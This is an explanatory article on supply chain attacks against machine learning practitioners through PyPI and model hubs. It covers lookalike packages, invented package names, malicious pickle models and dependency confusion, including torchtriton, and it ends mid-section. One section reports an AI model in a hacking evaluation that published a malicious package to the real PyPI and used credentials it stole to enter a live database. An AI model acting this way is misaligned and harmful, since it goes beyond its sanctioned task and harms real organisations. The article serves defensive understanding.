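# Supply chain attacks through open source machine learning and AI security packages

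## How do machine learning packages and models reach the machines that run them?

In a software supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with a library, build tool or shared file instead of breaking into victims' machines directly. Victims who trust the compromised software or files then bring them onto their own machines during ordinary work. This works because developers write only a small part of the software they run. The rest comes from packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people publish for anyone to install.

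Most machine learning practitioners work in Python and install their software from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python packages. They usually download trained models from model hubs, public sites where people share models and datasets. The best known, Hugging Face, holds over two million models, according to 2026 Stanford AI Index figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Almost anyone can publish on PyPI or Hugging Face.

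Some packages on PyPI manage or secure AI systems. For example, AI gateways route requests to many AI providers and store a key for each, and red-team tools attack an AI system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Attackers have targeted these packages too. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how, in early 2026, attackers published a release of LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway, with hidden code that stole cloud credentials and other secrets.

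### From an install command to files on disk

To install a package, a user types a short command that names it. The command usually runs pip, Python's standard installer, which looks up the name in the index and starts with the most recent version unless the user asked for a particular one.

In an example from pip's *Dependency Resolution*, a user asks for an invented package, tea, which depends on hot-water, spoon and cup, among others. pip picks the newest spoon and the newest cup, then looks up what those need. The newest cup conflicts with the chosen spoon, so pip tries older versions. The sample output shows it downloading eleven versions of cup in search of a compatible one.

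A user who asks for one package may also receive transitive dependencies, which are installed because another package needs them. According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, pip cannot work out the full dependency tree beforehand because it would have to download too much to learn what each package requires. Two people who run the same command a week apart may therefore get different code, and neither of them requested most of the packages by name.

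Python packages come in two formats, wheels and source distributions, which the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* compares. A wheel is a ZIP archive that contains exactly the files the installer must copy. Pip unpacks it into site-packages, the folder where Python looks for installed code. A source distribution is an archive of the project's raw source. If pip finds no wheel that suits the machine, it builds one from the source distribution, using the build tool the project specifies. Each wheel also lists its files with a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) for each, as a check that the download arrived intact. This check doesn't protect against a malicious publisher, who also writes the list.

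### Downloading and loading a model

Models are distributed in a similar way. On Hugging Face, each model has its own repository, a folder of files with a recorded history of changes. A typical repository holds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and a configuration file that describes the model's structure. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes how a single line of code downloads and loads both with the company's Transformers library.

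A second, underlying library downloads the files and keeps copies in a cache folder on the machine. By default, it downloads the latest version on the repository's main branch, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. As with pip, the user gets whatever the publisher uploaded last. To get the same files every time, a user has to name a revision. The surest choice is the full identifier of one recorded change, because a repository's owner can move a label such as "v1.0" to different files.

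A repository can contain any kind of file. One example in the same Hugging Face guide downloads a Python script from a dataset repository. The guide also shows how to download only certain file types, for instance to skip the older weight files when the safetensors versions are enough.

Downloading a model only puts files on the disk. The danger comes when a program loads them, turning the stored weights back into objects in memory. PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers build models, traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can run code when a program loads a file. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and their description, with no executable code, and Transformers uses it wherever the repository offers it. Loading a model also requires installing software, since both Hugging Face libraries are Python packages with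 their own dependencies.

### When a package's code runs

A package can do harm only after Python executes some of its code, which can happen at installation, at import, or whenever Python starts. The code runs with the permissions of the person who launched Python, so it can read that person's files, including any passwords and keys in them.

When pip installs a package from a source distribution, it has to build the package first, and the build can run arbitrary code supplied by the project. The Python Enhancement Proposal *PEP 427*, which defined the wheel format, gave this as one reason for creating the format. Installing from a wheel only copies files. A user who accepts only wheels prevents this kind of attack but remains exposed to others.

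When a program imports a package, Python finds the file, reads it, compiles it and executes all of its top-level code, according to the Python documentation's *What's New in Python 3.15*. This happens without the programmer calling any function, and one import commonly triggers imports of further packages. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, lets a programmer mark an import as lazy, so that the package's code runs only when the program first uses the package.

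Python also runs code before the user's program starts. Each time Python starts, it loads a module named site, which searches the site-packages folder for start-up configuration files. These files have legitimate uses, such as telling Python where else to look for code or setting up a package early. But any package can place such a file in the folder, and the file can make Python run code. According to the Python documentation's *site* page, Python runs that code whether or not the program uses the package.

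Malicious code in an installed package can therefore run without the package being imported. Suppose an analyst installs an evaluation library, and one of its dependencies includes a malicious start-up file. Even if the analyst never imports the library, the code runs the next time they use pip or run an unrelated Python script. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* describes a case from October 2026, LiteLLM version 1.107.0, whose code ran every time Python started.

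Many developers keep a separate virtual environment, an isolated folder of packages, for each project. A start-up file in one environment then affects only the Python programs that run there. But the environment isolates only packages, so code running in it still has the user's access to the rest of the machine.

*PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) changes how Python packages run code at start-up. It cites recent supply chain attacks that used the old start-up files, in which a package could include free-form lines of code. Python 3.15 introduced a separate type of file that names a function to run, and from version 3.18 Python will ignore the free-form lines. Anyone who lists the folder will then be able to tell which packages run code at start-up. Python's Steering Council accepted the proposal but asked for a plainer statement that a malicious package, once installed, can still run code whenever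 Python starts. The change makes that code easier for a person or a scanner to inspect.

### How a release is made

A package's maintainers usually keep its source code in a repository on a site such as GitHub. To make a release, they use a build tool to turn a chosen version of the code into a source distribution and one or more wheels, then upload those files to PyPI. The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* describes each step as one a maintainer can do by hand with a few commands. Many projects use a build pipeline instead, an automated service that tests, builds and publishes the software.

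PyPI accepts uploads from anyone who presents a valid credential for the project. Traditionally, this is a publishing token, a string of characters that lets its holder upload new versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* on the LiteLLM attack notes that because these tokens are long-lived, a thief can use one long after stealing it, even if nobody noticed the theft. PyPI instead recommends trusted publishing, in which it accepts uploads from a named build pipeline using short-lived credentials.

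The traditional publishing process does not tie the uploaded file to the project's source code. An attacker with a stolen token can upload a file that was not built from the project's repository, without leaving any trace there. The code a user reads on GitHub may therefore differ from the code that pip installs.

Build pipelines are another weak point. They install their own tools and packages, often automatically, and must hold credentials while they run. A compromised tool can expose the credentials used to publish the package being built.

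### The credentials at stake

Attackers who get code onto a developer's machine or into a pipeline mostly look for credentials. Four kinds recur in the incidents.

| Credential | What it allows | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing token | Uploading new versions of a package | Reach everyone who installs the package |
| Source repository token | Reading or changing code on a site such as GitHub | Alter the code or the release process, and look for further secrets |
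| Cloud credentials | Using an organisation's rented computers and storage | Copy data and models, or run up computing bills |
| Model API key | Using a commercial AI model, with charges to the owner | Use the model at the owner's expense, or resell the access |

Stolen publishing and repository tokens let an attack spread. PyPI describes a cycle in which malicious code steals tokens from the machines of people who install it, and attackers use those tokens to compromise more packages and steal their users' tokens. Attackers can also profit from stolen cloud credentials and model API keys without compromising another package.

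A single theft can include several kinds of credentials. In the LiteLLM case, Cesarano and Monperrus list the keys administrators use to log in to other computers, cloud credentials, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers.

### Why machine learning work is exposed

Much of the exposure comes from the number of packages involved. Cesarano and Monperrus counted them for a reference set of 48 open source projects that together cover the work from collecting data to serving a finished model. They included a project only if a primary source documented its use in production. The projects declare 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, and these resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and their dependencies, which operators did not choose themselves, add another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

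The count covers a whole stack, much of it server software in languages other than Python, so no single laptop holds all of it. The researchers used a language model to suggest candidate projects, then checked them. The count is too low in one respect, because they did not trace the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++.

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) made a smaller measurement and found that installing 39 common Python libraries brought in 88 distinct packages, maintained by 128 separate PyPI accounts. An attacker who took over any one of those accounts could put code into some of these packages. A search for known vulnerabilities in the same packages found none, but such a search covers only flaws already on record and could not predict an account takeover.

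Packages for building AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks, rely heavily on a few shared components. *ADK Arena* (2026) examined 51 agent frameworks and found that a breaking change in pydantic, a library that checks the form of data, would reach 75% of them. A malicious release of pydantic could reach the same frameworks. In the measurement of common libraries, pydantic and the packages it needs depended on 14 PyPI accounts. *ADK Arena* also found that 74% of the links between frameworks appear in the source code but not in the declared dependencies, so an organisation that takes its inventory from declared dependencies will miss them.

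Dependency chains can also be many levels deep. *PyPitfall* (2025) found one package on PyPI with 117 dependencies across 23 levels. Few users will encounter a case this extreme, but a user is unlikely to notice a bad package even five or six levels down.

Working habits add to the risk. Machine learning tools change quickly, and people tend to install new releases as they appear. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs specified no version and so fetched the latest one. Practitioners also share notebooks, which are documents that mix text with runnable code. Notebooks often begin with install commands, so a colleague who runs one months later installs the packages the author chose and, if the author fixed no versions, gets newer code than the author tried. AI coding agents now run install commands too, and Real Python advises developers to make agents ask for approval first, because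 an agent may install a package that it invented or that an attacker planted.

A practitioner's computer also holds cloud credentials, because training a model usually means renting processors. Calling a commercial model takes an API key, and someone who compares several models will have several keys. Practitioners often store these credentials in plain files or in environment variables, which are settings that every program inherits when it starts. A package that runs code during installation or at start-up can read them. An AI gateway holds the keys for a whole organisation in one place.

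### Four routes in

Attackers have reached these machines through lookalike packages, dependency confusion, hijacked packages and malicious model files. These routes differ in what the attacker must first control and in what a cautious user could have noticed.

The publisher of a lookalike package chooses its name or description so that people mistake it for another package. The attacker needs no access to anyone else's account. They register a new project and wait for someone to mistype or misread a name or follow a bad recommendation. According to PyPI, most malware on the index arrives as new packages that either have names close to familiar ones or that attackers plan to persuade people to install. The index receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on outside security researchers to scan for malicious ones. Users who check a project's name and history have a fair chance of spotting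 a lookalike.

Dependency confusion can happen even when the user enters the correct package name. If an organisation keeps a private package on its own server, an attacker can publish a package with the same name on the public index. An installer that checks both places may then choose the public package over the private one.

In a takeover, the attacker publishes a malicious version of a package that people already use. Takeovers are rarer than lookalikes, but the attacker doesn't have to attract users, because the package has the right name and years of history, and existing users receive the malicious version through a routine update. According to PyPI, attackers either exploit weak security in a project's repository, release process or accounts, or steal tokens from developers who installed another compromised package. PyPI traced the malicious early 2026 releases of LiteLLM and another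 package, telnyx, to an API token that leaked through a compromise involving Trivy, a security scanner.

An attacker can upload a model to a hub with malicious code embedded in a pickle file or shipped alongside the model. The code runs on the machine of anyone who loads the model. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a February 2024 disclosure by security researchers of about one hundred such models on Hugging Face. An organisation that vets every package it installs from PyPI can still be exposed, because the model file is downloaded separately, without pip.

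## How are practitioners led to install packages that were never genuine?

In typosquatting, the oldest kind of lookalike attack, the attacker registers a package name one or two letters away from a popular one. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of package names that AI models invent, cites a catalogue of thousands of such attacks on PyPI and on npm, the main index for JavaScript packages. Other lookalikes also catch people who make no typing mistakes. The attacker adds a plausible word to a well-known brand so that the package passes for an official tool, or copies the real project's author name and web address onto the package's page.

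Imitation seems to be growing. *Targeted open source malware attacks on developers soar* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports figures from Sonatype, a company that sells protection against such attacks. Of the open source malware that Sonatype classified, 47.3% imitates trusted software or developer tools, up from a yearly average of 14% between 2021 and 2024. Public warnings about malicious packages rose from 21 in 2023 to 1,576 in 2025. Part of that rise may come from companies scanning more packages and so finding more malware. Better detection does not as easily explain the larger share of imitations, though that share depends on how Sonatype classifies malware.

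New AI products suit this kind of attack. When one suddenly becomes popular, many people look for its Python package before they know the official package's name, or whether one exists.

### The fake DeepSeek and Alibaba packages

On 29 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were new and popular, someone uploaded two packages to PyPI, deepseeek (with an extra "e") and deepseekai. The account had shown no other activity since its creation in June 2023. Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* describes the attack. Each package added a command to the user's machine, and the theft began only when the user ran that command. Hidden code then collected details of the user and the computer and copied the environment variables, including any API keys in them. Comments in the code suggested that the attacker had used an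 AI assistant to write it.

Positive Technologies, a security company, flagged both packages through its service that monitors new PyPI uploads for malware. After the company reported them, PyPI quarantined both at 16:21 UTC, which blocks installation while administrators examine a suspected project, and deleted them about twenty minutes later. Before the quarantine, people could install deepseeek for 29 minutes and deepseekai for eight.

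The packages had 222 downloads in that time, but few appear to be people installing software. Browsers, scripts and other tools accounted for 186, and another 18 came from bandersnatch, a program that organisations use to automatically maintain their own copy of PyPI. The remaining 18 were made with pip. Positive Technologies named no victims and called the attack relatively harmless, but noted that it could have reached many more people had it gone unnoticed for longer.

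Four months later, another attacker hid malicious code in a model file. On 19 May 2025, three packages appeared on PyPI that were presented as a toolkit for the AI services of Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud platform, but contained no toolkit. Importing two of them immediately loaded a bundled PyTorch model, which ran the attacker's code. PyTorch model files of this kind are essentially zipped pickle files, which can run code when loaded.

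ReversingLabs, the security company that reported all three packages, believes the attacker hid malware in a model file because security tools had only begun to scan such files for it. People had long treated models as data. ReversingLabs found the code after improving its tools for unpacking model files. *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025), from the security company JFrog, described two of the packages on 22 May and gave the publisher's username as ai-aliyun.

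The code took the machine's network address, basic information about the logged-in user, and the Git configuration file, which usually contains a developer's name and email address. It also looked for the name of the user's organisation in the settings of AliMeeting, a video-conferencing program popular in China, so ReversingLabs concluded that the attacker was probably targeting developers there. ReversingLabs could not tell how the attacker expected victims to find the packages, but thought deceptive messages had probably played a part.

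The packages stayed up for less than a day, and ReversingLabs estimated about 1,600 downloads. Unlike Positive Technologies, it did not break them down by download tool. The attacker published more than a dozen releases across the three names, and a mirror or scanner may fetch each release separately. The higher download count therefore does not show that this attack reached more people than the DeepSeek one.

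### AI-themed lookalikes in 2026

Some of the newest lookalike packages target people's use of AI. In April 2026 JFrog identified hermes-px, a PyPI package that posed as a private proxy for passing users' requests to an AI model. VPN Central's *Trojanized PyPI package hermes-px steals AI prompts* reports that it stole the conversations it carried. The package also included an altered copy of the leaked instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which probably made the fake service seem more capable. For a company whose staff paste source code or customer data into prompts, this theft could be as serious as losing a password.

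Several other lookalikes borrowed Anthropic's name. OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, lists them with descriptions from Amazon Inspector, Amazon's scanning service. OSV's *MAL-2026-5273* (2026) describes anthropy, which appeared on 5 June and has a name similar to that of the company's real Python package, anthropic. Importing anthropy gave a remote attacker control of a command line on the victim's machine. The package anthropickit, described in OSV's *MAL-2026-5755* (2026), appeared nine days later and had no working features. During installation it copied the user's keys for logging in to other computers, along with any environment variable whose name suggested a password, key or token.

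The third, anthropic-setup, appeared on npm in August and posed as a tool for setting up access to Anthropic's models. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-12510* (2026), the package asked for the user's model API key, saved it, and changed the settings of the user's Anthropic software so that requests went to an unrelated server. The server's operator could have read those requests.

A fourth package, also from August, imitated two organisations. Its name, mlflow-otel-instrumentor, suggested an add-on for MLflow, a popular tool for tracking machine learning experiments. OSV's *MAL-2026-14384* (2026) notes that its listed author was the support team of Amazon's cloud business, but the package fetched its malicious code from an unrelated site.

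OSV's records show what the attackers were after, but they include no download counts, so it is unclear from them whether any of these four packages reached a real user. Two of the packages and hermes-px targeted things that a general-purpose thief might overlook, namely model API keys and the text of conversations with AI models, or the credentials around them.

Some malicious packages that reach AI developers have no AI theme. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a campaign that the security company Island traced back to 25 September. The eight packages posed as small general tools, such as a mail parser, a web reader and a library for colouring text. Nothing about them suggests that the attacker was targeting AI users in particular rather than developers of any kind. The attacker designed the hidden code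 to stay inactive until it was running in a real project. At least one package also did what it promised, so a user who tried it would have seen nothing wrong.

Machine learning practitioners, who use the same index and the same kinds of tools, could still have installed these packages. Uninstalling a package did not remove the infection, because the malware left behind a Python start-up file.

### Package names that AI models invent

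When people ask an AI model for code, the answer often includes packages to install. Sometimes the model invents a plausible name for a package that does not exist, and the install command fails. But attackers who learn which names models tend to invent can register one on PyPI, publish malware under it and wait for someone else to get the same suggestion. This tactic is called slopsquatting, a term that the reference list of *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson, a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation.

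In *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security 2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how often language models recommend packages that do not exist. They tested 16 commercial and open models on about 40,000 programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and the rest written by language models. According to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 distinct names.

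Spracklen and colleagues found that the rate of invented package names averaged about 5% for the commercial models and about 22% for the open ones. To test whether the inventions were random, they took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times, and 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker needs this repetition, because registering an invented name only works if a model suggests it again.

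*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the experiment in May 2026 with five leading models and 199,840 generated answers. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were for packages that did not exist, only slightly below the commercial average in the earlier study. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of all five. Newer models have come out since, and an agent that looks up each name on PyPI before installing it should do better than a model that answers from memory.

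Looking up the name is not a complete defence, however. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own computer. Their tool first checked whether each suggested package existed on PyPI. A classifier, a program trained to sort examples into categories, then judged the package by its name and public details. With both steps, 76% of runs over 300 prompts produced code without invented packages.

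Half of the names that the tool flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so the first check alone would have passed them. Examples include pil and faiss. Programmers write those names in their code to use an image library and a search library that PyPI lists as Pillow and, usually, faiss-cpu. Raj and Sahu did not report that these lookalikes were malicious. A lookup on PyPI only shows that somebody has registered the name, and the same limit applies to methods that prevent a model from writing any name missing from the index.

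No published report appears to document a criminal who registered a name because a model had invented it and then reached victims that way. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* provides the closest evidence. At least 23 of the names that the models invented had previously belonged to malicious packages. After the experiment ended, someone registered another of the invented names and published malware under it. That person may have taken the name from a model's output, but may equally have thought of it independently, since models tend to invent names that also sound plausible to people. The attack is clearly possible, and the measurements show a large supply of usable names, but how often criminals use them is unknown.

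### mlflow-ui, a malicious package from an AI model

In July 2026 an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, also exploited a package name that people had been told to install but nobody had registered. Anthropic was testing the model's hacking skills at the time. The company's first account is *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

An AI model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercise, had left the connection open. The model found a document telling the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that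 name, expecting the company's machines to install it. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, then uploaded the package to the real PyPI index.

Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One was a malware scanner at a security company, which installed new packages to examine them. The scanner exposed the company's credentials to the malware, and the model used them to get into a live database. PyPI's security systems then removed the package. Anthropic learned of the incident only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found the case the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

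Anthropic at first mainly blamed the faulty set-up and said the model had believed it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew much of this in a longer assessment. Its researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from the session to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs only about 1% of the time. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards carrying on and its conduct as reckless. In reruns, the model abandoned its original route to uploading the package only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet.

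Anthropic did not name the package in July, and outsiders tried to identify it. Corgea, a security company, suggested anthropickit because it stole credentials in a similar way. In early September, a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents proposed mlflow-ui instead. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) describes how the journalist then checked this suggestion against PyPI's public records, which showed that mlflow-ui had appeared on 18 July, that PyPI had quarantined it within 18 minutes, and that pip had downloaded it 19 times. Anthropic had written that the package was available for roughly an hour. The 18 minutes in PyPI's log is probably more accurate, since the OSV malware record is timestamped only 16 minutes after the project's creation.

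That record, OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), describes how mlflow-ui imitated MLflow. The package listed the "MLflow Community" as its author and linked to the real project, but provided none of MLflow's features. It collected environment variables and information about the machine and its network, then downloaded further code that searched for databases and their credentials. A practitioner who knew MLflow might well have mistaken the package for its official interface.

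### What download counts can and cannot show

In a July story listed in the AI Incident Database, BleepingComputer correctly reported that Anthropic's malicious package, mlflow-ui, had run on 15 real systems. But in September Anthropic concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that were installing new packages to test them. If so, no ordinary user installed mlflow-ui, even though PyPI's statistics show 19 downloads with pip.

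Scanners and mirrors download new packages automatically, so even a package that no one wants will gather some downloads. The 18 pip downloads of the DeepSeek packages could all have been automatic, because they took place within half an hour and scanners are likely to be among the first to fetch a new package. Download counts such as the 1,600 for the Alibaba packages give little idea of the number of victims unless someone separates out the automatic downloads.

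Hakan pointed out that the real MLflow package had 778,243 downloads on the day the fake mlflow-ui appeared, and calculated that if 1% had gone to the fake, it would have stolen the credentials of about 7,800 users. Nothing in the case supports the 1%, since the fake package probably reached no ordinary users during its short life. Speed still mattered, because many people look for a popular package and could install a lookalike by mistake.

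Counts of attacks can be misleading because they may include packages that criminals did not publish. JFrog's *Multi-Stage Malware Attack on PyPI* originally described a package called chimera-sandbox-extensions as malware aimed at users of a development platform. In June 2025 a security team told JFrog that the team had published the package to test its own company's defences. OSV also lists mlflow-ui alongside criminals' packages, although no criminal was involved.

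Download counts can also understate installations. When an organisation keeps its own copy of PyPI, its staff install packages from that copy, and PyPI counts only the download that created it. A malicious package may remain in the copy after PyPI has deleted the original. One download by a mirroring tool could therefore represent no installations or many, and only the organisation's own records can show which.

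## What is dependency confusion, and how did it reach PyTorch?

In dependency confusion, the victim requests a package by its correct name, but two package indexes offer a package under that name and the installer picks the fake one.

Many organisations keep packages written for internal use on a private index, a server that works like PyPI but serves only their own staff. Staff also need public packages, so they set their installers to check both indexes. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal for preventing dependency confusion attacks, traces them to the lack of a single register of Python package names. Each index keeps its own list, and installers normally merge the lists and treat everything under one name as versions of one package, even when different people published them.

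### An example

Suppose a company called Fernhill keeps a private package, fernhill-metrics, at version 1.4. A stranger learns the name and publishes an unrelated package under the same name on PyPI, numbered 9.0. An analyst at Fernhill then uses pip to install fernhill-metrics. According to pip's documentation, pip checks every index it is configured to use, gives none priority, and picks the highest version that fits the request. It therefore installs the stranger's version 9.0.

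Now suppose the analyst uses an installer that searches the private index first and stops as soon as it finds the name. It installs version 1.4 without checking the stranger's package, which has a higher version number.

The first outcome can occur even if the analyst does not type the name, because pip looks up fernhill-metrics in the same way when another internal tool depends on it.

Asking pip for exactly version 1.4 would also have worked here, because only the private index has a 1.4. But pip treats two files with the same name and version as interchangeable, wherever they come from, so a version number alone does not identify the publisher.

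### Alex Birsan's disclosure

The name "dependency confusion" became widely known in February 2021, when the security researcher Alex Birsan described how he had run code inside dozens of large companies. He had the idea the previous summer. Threatpost, a security news site, reports that Birsan and another researcher, Justin Gardner, were testing PayPal's defences when Gardner found some of the company's internal code on GitHub. The code depended on several packages that were not on npm, the public JavaScript index, and so were presumably private. Birsan published packages on npm under those names to see whether PayPal's systems would switch to them, and they did.

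He then collected the names of other companies' private packages, which had leaked in public code and forum posts, and repeated the test on PyPI and RubyGems, the index for the Ruby language. Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* (2021) reported a total of more than 200 packages. The companies that installed them included Apple, Microsoft, Tesla, Uber and Netflix. Most of the affected companies had over 1,000 employees, which Birsan attributed to large organisations using more internal packages.

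More than three quarters of the responses he logged came from npm packages, but he had found far fewer private names to try in other languages, so this does not mean they were safer. He identified internal Ruby packages at only eight organisations, and four of the eight were vulnerable.

Birsan's packages reported the username, the computer's name and the folder they ran in. With the network address, this was just enough to help security teams identify the systems at risk. Every target had agreed to security testing, either through a public reward programme or by private arrangement. They paid him more than $130,000 in total, including $30,000 each from PayPal, Apple and Shopify.

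Sonatype's Brian Fox had described the weakness in 2017, and the company's scanners had flagged Birsan's packages from mid-2020. Birsan's disclosure showed how many well-funded companies were still vulnerable to it. Willison (2021), a Python developer who wrote about the disclosure the next day, singled out the pip option that adds a second index, because it makes pip install the highest version found on either index.

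Companies that run package services responded quickly. Microsoft published a white paper and registered the problem as a vulnerability in Azure Artifacts, its private package hosting service. Microsoft (2021) also changed the service to block public versions of private packages by default, though customers can turn this off. GitHub, which owns npm, advised companies in *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) to use scopes, prefixes on npm package names that only the owner can publish under. It noted that scopes prevent this kind of attack but not every other kind, and that renaming existing packages could take a lot of work.

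### The torchtriton package

Nearly two years later, the same weakness affected PyTorch. In December 2022, the project's nightly builds, which are experimental versions made automatically from the latest code, depended on a package called torchtriton. This was PyTorch's own packaging of Triton, a tool for writing code that runs on graphics processors. PyTorch kept torchtriton on its own index, which it had designed for use alongside PyPI, but nobody had registered the name on PyPI.

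Around Christmas 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious impostor package. People who used pip to install a PyTorch nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received it along with PyTorch. The stable releases were unaffected. SC Media cites the news site BleepingComputer, which counted more than 2,300 downloads.

Most of those downloads probably did not lead to data theft. SecurityWeek's *Malware Delivered to PyTorch Users in Supply Chain Attack* explains that the malicious code ran only when a program imported Triton, which PyTorch does not do by default. Some downloads may also have come from scanners and mirrors. Nobody appears to have published how many machines lost data.

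Where the code ran, it took the computer's name, a list of its user accounts, all environment variables, the Git configuration file and the user's keys for logging in to other computers, according to Ducklin's *PyTorch*, an article for the security company Sophos. It also took up to 1,000 other files from the user's home folder, each smaller than about 100 kilobytes. Ducklin pointed out that people who install nightly builds are often developers of PyTorch or of products based on it, so their keys may give access to company build and production servers.

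PyTorch's notice of 31 December said the mix-up happened because "the PyPI index takes precedence". This is not quite how pip works, since pip ranks versions, not indexes. *Secure Your Python Projects with Dummies*, from the AI security company Protect AI, reports that the uploader had given the package a higher version number than PyTorch's own. Listing the private index first is no defence in pip, which ignores the order of indexes.

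### The uploader's explanation

According to a message on the server that received the stolen data, the operation was research into which companies were vulnerable, and the data would be deleted once the researcher had reported the problem. On 1 January the uploader again described the operation as research in a statement to BleepingComputer, apologised and said that all the data was gone. The uploader claimed to have reported the problem to Facebook on 29 December and offered to hand over the package. Facebook's parent company, Meta, had by then passed PyTorch to the Linux Foundation.

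The uploader admitted that taking so much data was a mistake, but said they had done it because, in earlier tests, a computer's name and username had often not been enough to identify the victim. Birsan had collected little more than those details and had found them sufficient.

Security professionals quoted by SC Media disagreed about how to judge the uploader. Tzachi Zornstain of Checkmarx said that no researcher should copy people's login keys. Yotam Perkal of Rezilion thought the act was not malicious, because the uploader had reported the problem before it became public, but he still thought it crossed an ethical line. Protect AI reports that the uploader made the package look popular by linking it to an unrelated GitHub project. Unlike Birsan's targets, the people who installed nightly builds had never agreed to a test. Whatever the uploader's motive, they had to assume that a stranger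 had held their keys, and Ducklin advised them to replace the keys at once.

PyTorch removed the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and reserved a name on PyPI with an empty package. SecurityWeek reports that the package reserved the new name, while Ducklin and Protect AI report that it reserved the old one. Both names needed protection, because anyone could have registered the new name if it was left unreserved and repeated the attack, and older set-ups might still have requested torchtriton.

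### Reserving names and limiting indexes

Protect AI recommends that organisations reserve their private package names on PyPI before anyone else does. The placeholder should be an empty package with a low version number, so that pip still installs the real one. This takes little effort and protects every user without any change to their settings. But it makes the private names public, and the organisation has to remember to do it for each new package. Stufft notes that some names are too generic to reserve and that some indexes have rules against registering names defensively.

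An organisation can also cut off access to PyPI and run a single internal index that holds both its own packages and approved copies of public ones. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs suggested this to SC Media after the PyTorch attack, but conceded that it takes much effort and works only if every developer's machine is configured correctly. The internal server must also keep public packages from replacing private ones, a protection Microsoft added to Azure Artifacts.

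A narrower measure is to tie a package to one index. Astral's *Package indexes* describes how to do this in uv, a newer Python installer from the same company. A project can require that torch, the PyTorch package, come only from PyTorch's index. In pip, the options for choosing an index apply to the whole command, not to a single package.

Tying individual packages to an index doesn't protect their transitive dependencies. One of Astral's example configurations installs torch from PyTorch's index and everything else from PyPI. In December 2022, installing a nightly build that way would still have brought in the fake torchtriton, because the rule covered only torch. Users would have had to tie torchtriton to PyTorch's index too, and few would have known it existed.

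Signed statements of where a package was built could also expose an impostor. SLSA (2024), the project behind a standard for secure builds, has explored this use.

### Searching indexes in order

By default, uv searches indexes in the order the user lists them, with PyPI last, and stops at the first one that has the package. Astral designed this to prevent dependency confusion and cites torchtriton as an example. A user who had listed PyTorch's index and installed the nightly build this way would have received the genuine torchtriton.

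The protection fails if the private index reports that it doesn't have the package, because uv then always moves on to PyPI. A private package that someone has deleted or moved is therefore exposed again. Originally uv also moved on when the private index rejected the user's login, but its developers changed this so that a failed login stops the search. They made one exception for PyTorch's index, which returns a "forbidden" error even when it just lacks a package.

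Some private indexes, including GitLab's, forward unauthenticated requests to a public index. uv can then download a public package from an address that the user believes is private. Users can prevent this by setting uv to always authenticate.

The order of the list also matters, because an index near the top can supply any package, including ones the user expects from PyPI. Users need to trust that index fully. Because uv ignores newer versions on later indexes, some users cannot get the version they need. Astral offers them two looser modes, both with "unsafe" in the name, and one behaves much like pip.

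Pip's users have asked for a similar feature for years. *Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion* (Ashutosh0x, 2026), a change to pip's code proposed in January, would let them search indexes in order but keep the current behaviour as the default. Pip's list of options did not include the feature in July 2026.

Changing the default would be hard because many people rely on merging. The Python Enhancement Proposal *PEP 766* notes that choosing by version number makes sense only if the indexes hold interchangeable files. In machine learning they often do not, because the standard labels on a wheel cannot fully describe which graphics processor it suits. Projects therefore publish builds for different hardware on separate indexes, and users must consult several at once, as PyTorch's nightly users did.

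### A standard for multiple indexes

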